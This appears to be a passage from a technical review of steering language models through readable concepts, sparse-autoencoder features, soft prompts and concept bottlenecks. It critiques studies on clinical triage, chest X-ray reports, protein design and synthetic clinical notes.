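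Word statistics offer another readable control. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* builds a table that scores every token by how much more common it is in texts of one reading level than in the others. While the model writes, the software adds a fixed bonus to the highest-scoring tokens among those the model already gives a high probability. Across three levels, from elementary to advanced, GPT-4o rated 84.5% of the texts as matching the requested level, compared with 37.1% for prompting. The test used a Llama 3.1 8B model without instruction training, which put prompting at a severe disadvantage. A teacher could look up any word's score in the table, but the table scores each token separately, so it can't describe sentence structure.

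A literature search found no soft-prompt system that writes to a requested reading level. *FPT* (2024) uses soft prompts to judge how difficult a text is. *Control Prefixes for Parameter-Efficient Text Generation* (Clive, Cao and Rei, 2021) describes the closest system that generates text, which uses trained prefixes to simplify sentences with a frozen model. One prefix describes the task, and others set four attributes, including output length relative to the original. Values are rounded to steps of 0.05, and each has its own trained vectors. A teacher could request a sentence 80% as long as the original and check its length with a word processor, but couldn't tell from the vectors what else the model had learned to change at that setting.

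## Can readable concepts direct models in medicine and biology?

Besides writing at a suitable reading level, a model used in medicine may have to judge the text it reads, for example by recognising an emergency in a patient's message. Readable concepts might let a developer see that the model had overlooked a dangerous drug combination and turn up the matching concept. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of correction on triage, which means picking out patients who need urgent help.

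### Correcting missed hazards

The test used 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, and 132 of those contained a hazard such as an allergic reaction or an overdose. The other 200 were real messages about patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes, and 12 of those contained a hazard. Three physicians judged every case.

Two models recommended what to do in each case. Steerling-8B, which is built around 33,732 named concepts, flagged 51 of the 144 hazards (35%), while Qwen 2.5 7B, an ordinary chat model, flagged 65 (45%).

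Qwen's hidden states seemed to contain much better information about which cases were hazardous than its answers did. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained on those hidden states, separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random hazardous case above a random benign one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

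Basu and colleagues tried four ways to correct the missed hazards:

1. **Concept steering:** for each case, choose the 20 Steerling concepts whose values differ most between detected and missed hazards, and hold them at a fixed value from 0 to 1.
2. **SAE clamping:** train a sparse autoencoder on Qwen's layer 14 and clamp the 20 features most associated with hazards.
3. **Activation patching:** subtract the average hidden state for missed hazards from the average for detected ones at layer 22, and add the result while the model writes.
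4. **Separator vector:** do the same at layer 23.

The last two are nearly the same difference-of-means method, one layer apart. These are the main results, with concept steering counted only on the physician-written cases:

| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections spoiled | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
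| SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

Steering with the chosen concepts worked no better than steering with random ones. Both results may largely reflect chance, because the researchers sampled Steerling's baseline answers from its probabilities. If the model had answered every case again and flagged 36% of them regardless of content, it would have corrected about 30 misses and missed about 30 cases it had previously detected.

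The researchers also tried adding a sentence to Steerling's prompt that asked it to "pay careful attention to any signs of clinical urgency" and listed examples. They plot the share of missed hazards this corrected but don't state the number or discuss the result. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether a plain instruction would have worked better than steering.

### How much did Qwen know?

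The probe was 96% accurate and Qwen's answers were 70% accurate, a gap of 26 points. Basu and colleagues report a 53-point gap between the model's internal knowledge and its output, but they calculate it by subtracting Qwen's 45% detection rate from the probe's 98% AUROC, which measure different things.

The probe may also have learned to tell the physician-written cases from the real messages. About 92% of the hazards came from the physician-written cases, and 73% of the benign cases were real messages, so a probe that only recognised which set a case came from would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The actual probe scored 0.96 at the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, which suggests that the wording made the cases much easier to classify. The published scores pool the two sets, so they don't show how well the probe separates hazardous from benign cases within each set.

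The answers may have been better than their scores suggest. A program counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained a listed phrase, such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". Advice to contact "the patient's healthcare provider" counted as a miss. A refined version of the program raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73% and cut the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39. Also, 21 of the hazards concerned privacy, which would not naturally call for emergency phrases.

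Basu and colleagues argue that the scoring doesn't bias their comparison, because the same program scored answers with and without steering. But if steering changes "the patient's provider" to "your provider", the program counts the hazard as corrected even though the advice is the same.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) also separates how a model reads a case from the form of its answer. It compared three medical SAE features in Gemma 3 4B under two formats on 60 triage cases. When a feature was active in both formats, its activity typically differed by less than 1%. Some apparent failures may therefore arise after the model has recognised the medical content.

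### Why the interventions may have failed

The SAE was poor. It had 16,384 features but was trained on only 62,662 tokens, fewer than four per feature. An average of 1,455 features were active at each token, compared with about ten in some Gemma 2 SAEs. Nearly a quarter of all features were associated with hazards, so the association was not very selective.

Clamping changed no answers, even at double strength, which is also strange. Basu and colleagues think later layers compensated for the edit. Yet a random direction at strength 1 changed the outcome in 14 cases, and passing hidden states through a poor SAE would normally disturb the text by itself. A software fault that kept the edit from reaching the model would produce the same result, though nothing in the paper confirms one.

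Steerling was not well suited to this test either. The researchers used version 0.1.2 of Guide Labs' model, a base model without the instruction tuning that helps a model follow a triage prompt. Even before steering, it flagged 33% of the hazardous cases and 33% of the benign ones among the real messages, so its answers did not distinguish between the two.

Steerling's concepts are general, although Basu and colleagues describe them as medical and say they come from "a curated medical atlas". Madsen and colleagues built the concept library from web text, code, mathematics and academic writing, using a labelling system called Atlas, whose name may explain the confusion. When they sorted the concepts by the Library of Congress classification, 38% fell under science and only 8%, or about 2,700, under medicine.

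The method chose the concepts that differed most between detected and missed hazards, in either direction, rather than looking for hazards directly. Even these concepts had nearly the same average value in both groups (0.053 and 0.051). This may be why the best setting was 0, which switches the supposed hazard concepts off.

Basu and colleagues also overrode values in the concept layer, whereas Guide Labs adds concept directions to the hidden states. In *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) tested 100 concepts and found that adding directions made the requested subjects appear much more strongly in the text than overriding values did. In that test, the model had to write about a subject, which is easier than judging whether a patient is in danger.

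The separator vector did best, but the researchers computed it from the same 65 detected and 79 missed hazards on which they tested it, so its 24% correction rate would probably be lower on new cases. At strength 5, it had a net gain of 10, compared with a net loss of 6 for a random direction, so the direction seems to matter. The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random direction at strength 10.

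More seriously, these results count only hazardous cases. A vector that made Qwen write "call 911" in every answer would correct all 79 misses and lose no correct detections, but it would also increase false alarms from 40 to 256. Without results for the benign cases, we can't tell whether steering made Qwen better at distinguishing hazardous cases from benign ones or just made it warn of emergencies more often.

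The study is reasonable evidence that these particular edits did not repair two small models, but weak evidence for its broader conclusion that steering cannot reliably turn a model's internal knowledge into correct answers. Basu and colleagues also suggest using a probe, without steering, to flag doubtful cases for a person to review. A hospital would first have to confirm on its own messages that the probe works.

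### Sparse features in X-ray reports

*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) reports finding clinical concepts in the hidden states of general-purpose Qwen and Gemma models. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues (2026) went further and used SAE features to change what three models wrote about chest X-rays.

Their SAEs had 32,768 features, with at most 64 active at each token. They switched off about 500 candidate features one at a time and counted the errors in 100 validation reports, rather than relying on each feature's association with errors. To steer, they set harmful features to zero and doubled helpful ones. They added only the resulting difference to the hidden states at four layers, because replacing the hidden states with the SAE's approximation had sharply degraded the reports.

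GREEN is a language model that scores each report by comparing it with a radiologist's and counting significant errors. The reports' average GREEN score rose from 27.7% to 28.8% for RadVLM, from 28.5% to 31.4% for LLaVA-Rad and from 22.3% to 24.9% for CheXOne.

A better GREEN score did not always mean fewer errors. Across 3,314 test reports, steering RadVLM reduced missed findings by 654 but added 1,112 false ones, and total errors rose from 15,379 to 16,014. The score still improved because a recovered finding raises it more than an invented one lowers it. On a second collection of X-rays, steering the same model reduced total errors by 713.

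In one layer, switching off any one of 80 candidate features reduced false findings but increased the number of missing findings. A radiologist could use this to choose which kind of error to avoid, but no single feature controlled overall accuracy.

### Concept bottlenecks for proteins

Readable concepts have worked better where a program can calculate them. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, with a different letter for each of the 20 common kinds. A protein language model learns to fill in missing letters. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) added a layer of 718 concepts to such models, with 24 million to 3 billion parameters. Some concepts describe a protein's function or the organism it comes from, and others are physical properties such as weight and electric charge.

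One of these properties is GRAVY, which measures how strongly a protein repels water. Each amino acid has a fixed value on a standard scale, and GRAVY is the average over the chain. Take a tiny chain of isoleucine (4.5), alanine (1.8), glycine (−0.4) and lysine (−3.9):

GRAVY = (4.5 + 1.8 − 0.4 − 3.9) / 4 = 0.5

Replacing isoleucine with serine (−0.8) lowers the average to about −0.83.

The model summarises the whole protein in one vector and predicts every concept's value from it. The rest of the model is built like the bottlenecks for text, with a second channel, a loss that discourages overlap between the two channels, and a linear final layer that scores each amino acid.

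To change a property, the software follows these steps:

1. Use gradients to find the amino acids that do most to keep the property from moving the right way.
2. Blank them out, up to 5% of the chain.
3. Set the concept to the wanted value.
4. Have the model fill in the blanks.

Choosing the positions this way doubled the effect compared with blanking them at random.

The researchers compared this design with models that receive the concepts as tags, much like control codes, and trained all of them on the same data. They tested 14 properties that can be calculated from the sequence. The concept bottleneck moved a property in the requested direction nearly every time, over 15% more often than the other models, and the average change was three times as large. When they requested changes to both GRAVY and charge, 94% of the proteins changed in the requested direction on both, compared with about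 25% expected by chance.

These figures count any movement in the right direction, however small. The simplest tag model was also at a disadvantage because its positions were blanked at random. The tests covered only properties with a formula, so they don't show that the model could give a protein a requested biological function.

In a more practical test, the researchers redesigned siltuximab, an antibody drug with a large water-repelling patch that may make it less soluble. They allowed at most five edits per design. The concept model lowered GRAVY, a measure of how strongly a protein repels water, more than every competitor except LaMBO-2, which uses a classifier to guide its designs. The researchers judged the designs by computer and did not make the proteins.

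The concepts reduce prediction quality only slightly. On a set of antibodies, the 24-million-parameter concept model had a perplexity of 4.29, compared with 4.57 and 4.07 for the two tag models. At 150 million parameters, the concept model did somewhat worse than both, with 3.20 compared with 2.62 and 2.74.

A biologist can also check the final layer's weights before using the model. For electric charge, the weights were negative for acidic amino acids and positive for basic ones, as chemistry predicts. The researchers also deliberately trained a faulty model in which the values for aromaticity, the share of amino acids with a certain ring structure, were badly scaled. Its weights for aromaticity were almost zero, and setting that concept had no effect.

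### Why a formula is easier to steer than a judgement

Every training label for GRAVY is exact. Each amino acid adds a fixed amount to the total, so a concept can raise GRAVY by making some amino acids more likely than others, which a linear layer does well. Anyone can then recalculate GRAVY for the generated sequence.

A clinical hazard has no such formula, because no word in a message adds a fixed amount of danger. Ibuprofen is safe for most people but can be dangerous for someone with kidney disease, and physicians may disagree about how urgent that combination is.

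Steering also has to do different things in the two tasks. A protein designer wants every output to have less of a property, so the same steering adjustment can help each time. A triage model has to flag some patients as urgent and reassure others, and steering it towards "urgent" in every case does not help it tell them apart.

Even an exact formula for one property doesn't measure a protein's other properties. *Steering Protein Language Models* (2025) applied steering vectors to protein models without a concept layer. In *Off-Manifold Collapse in Guided Protein Language Models* (2026), strong steering towards solubility produced a chain made entirely of glycine, the simplest amino acid. The classifier used for steering rated this chain almost certainly soluble but gave a low score to the unsteered protein, which used all 20 amino acids and was predicted to fold properly.

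This is the same failure that made PPLM repeat "experiment" when pushed too hard towards science. One response is to discard the damaged proteins after generating them. *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models* (2026) instead proposes correcting the hidden state to keep it in a region the model normally uses.

### Writing clinical notes from stated facts

Readable attributes have a more natural use in producing artificial patient records. Hospitals can rarely share real records, so researchers generate substitutes for training and testing software. *SynthTextEval* (2025) follows CTRL's method and places each patient's diagnoses, billing codes, gender and ethnicity before the note during training. To generate a note, the system draws a set of labels from the training data. As with CTRL's date codes, using a label such as ethnicity can also reproduce other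 details that appeared with it in the real records.

*Privacy-Preserving Generation of Clinical Narratives from Medical Terminologies* (2025) uses medical terms as the labels. Its system, Term2Note, writes each section of a clinical note from that section's terms, with a mathematical limit on how much the training can reveal about any one patient. Software trained on these notes did about as well as software trained on real ones. Clinicians preferred the notes to those from other generators but still found problems with their clinical reliability. The paper proposes adding automatic checks, such as whether the medication fits the condition.

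In *Generating Diverse and Verified Synthetic Clinical Notes with Labels by Construction* (November 2026), a program first samples up to about 50 attributes for each patient, including name, age, diseases and treatments, along with the letter's style, length and difficulty. A language model then writes the discharge letter from these attributes. Each type of attribute is already marked as private or not, so the letters come with labels for testing software that removes personal details. Some letters contain deliberate traps, such as a patient who shares a name with a disease.

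Checking that such a letter mentions the requested drug is easy. Whether the drug suits the patient is again a clinical judgement.

### Soft prompts for clinical tasks

Soft prompts appeal to hospitals because one frozen model can serve many tasks. The broadest recent test is *A Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning Approach through Multitask Prompt Distillation and Decomposition* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), which trained a shared prompt on 21 datasets and tested it on ten others. The tasks were finding medical terms, linking them, answering questions, judging whether one statement follows from another, and summarizing.

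They first trained a separate soft prompt of 100 vectors for each kind of task, then combined what these had learned into one shared prompt, P. To adapt it to a new task, they multiply each of its numbers by two small factors:

new prompt(i, j) = P(i, j) · u(i) · v(j)

Here i is the position in the prompt and j is the position in the vector. For Llama 3.1 8B, P contains 100 × 4,096 = 409,600 numbers, but u and v together contain 4,196, and only these change for a new task.

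The averages below combine accuracy, F1 and word-overlap scores on a scale from 0 to 1. The radiology column shows word overlap with human-written summaries.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, average | Llama, radiology summaries | gpt-oss 20B, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 0.699 | 0.364 | 0.746 |
| Shared soft prompt | 0.691 | 0.357 | 0.739 |
| LoRA | 0.674 | 0.342 | 0.724 |
| Ordinary soft prompt | 0.625 | 0.301 | 0.679 |

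The shared prompt performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning and better than LoRA, although Peng and colleagues estimated that LoRA trained 1,000 to 10,000 times as many parameters for each new task. Its lead was larger when training examples were scarce. With a single example of a new summarizing task, it scored 0.158, compared with 0.094 for LoRA and 0.041 for an ordinary soft prompt.

However, the shared prompt had already been trained on the 21 other datasets, while the ordinary soft prompt, and apparently LoRA, started from scratch. The shared prompt's lead may therefore come more from the extra medical training than from the use of soft prompts. Peng and colleagues measured how well the models did each task, but did not test whether a prompt could set an attribute such as the tone or detail of a summary.

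Ordinary soft prompts also did poorly in *Optimizing Clinical Temporal Relation Extraction With Large Language Models*, a study of how well models work out the order of events in medical records. GatorTron-Base, a medical model with 345 million parameters, reached F1 scores of 71 to 73% with soft prompts, compared with 87% with full fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B reached only 49% with soft prompts.
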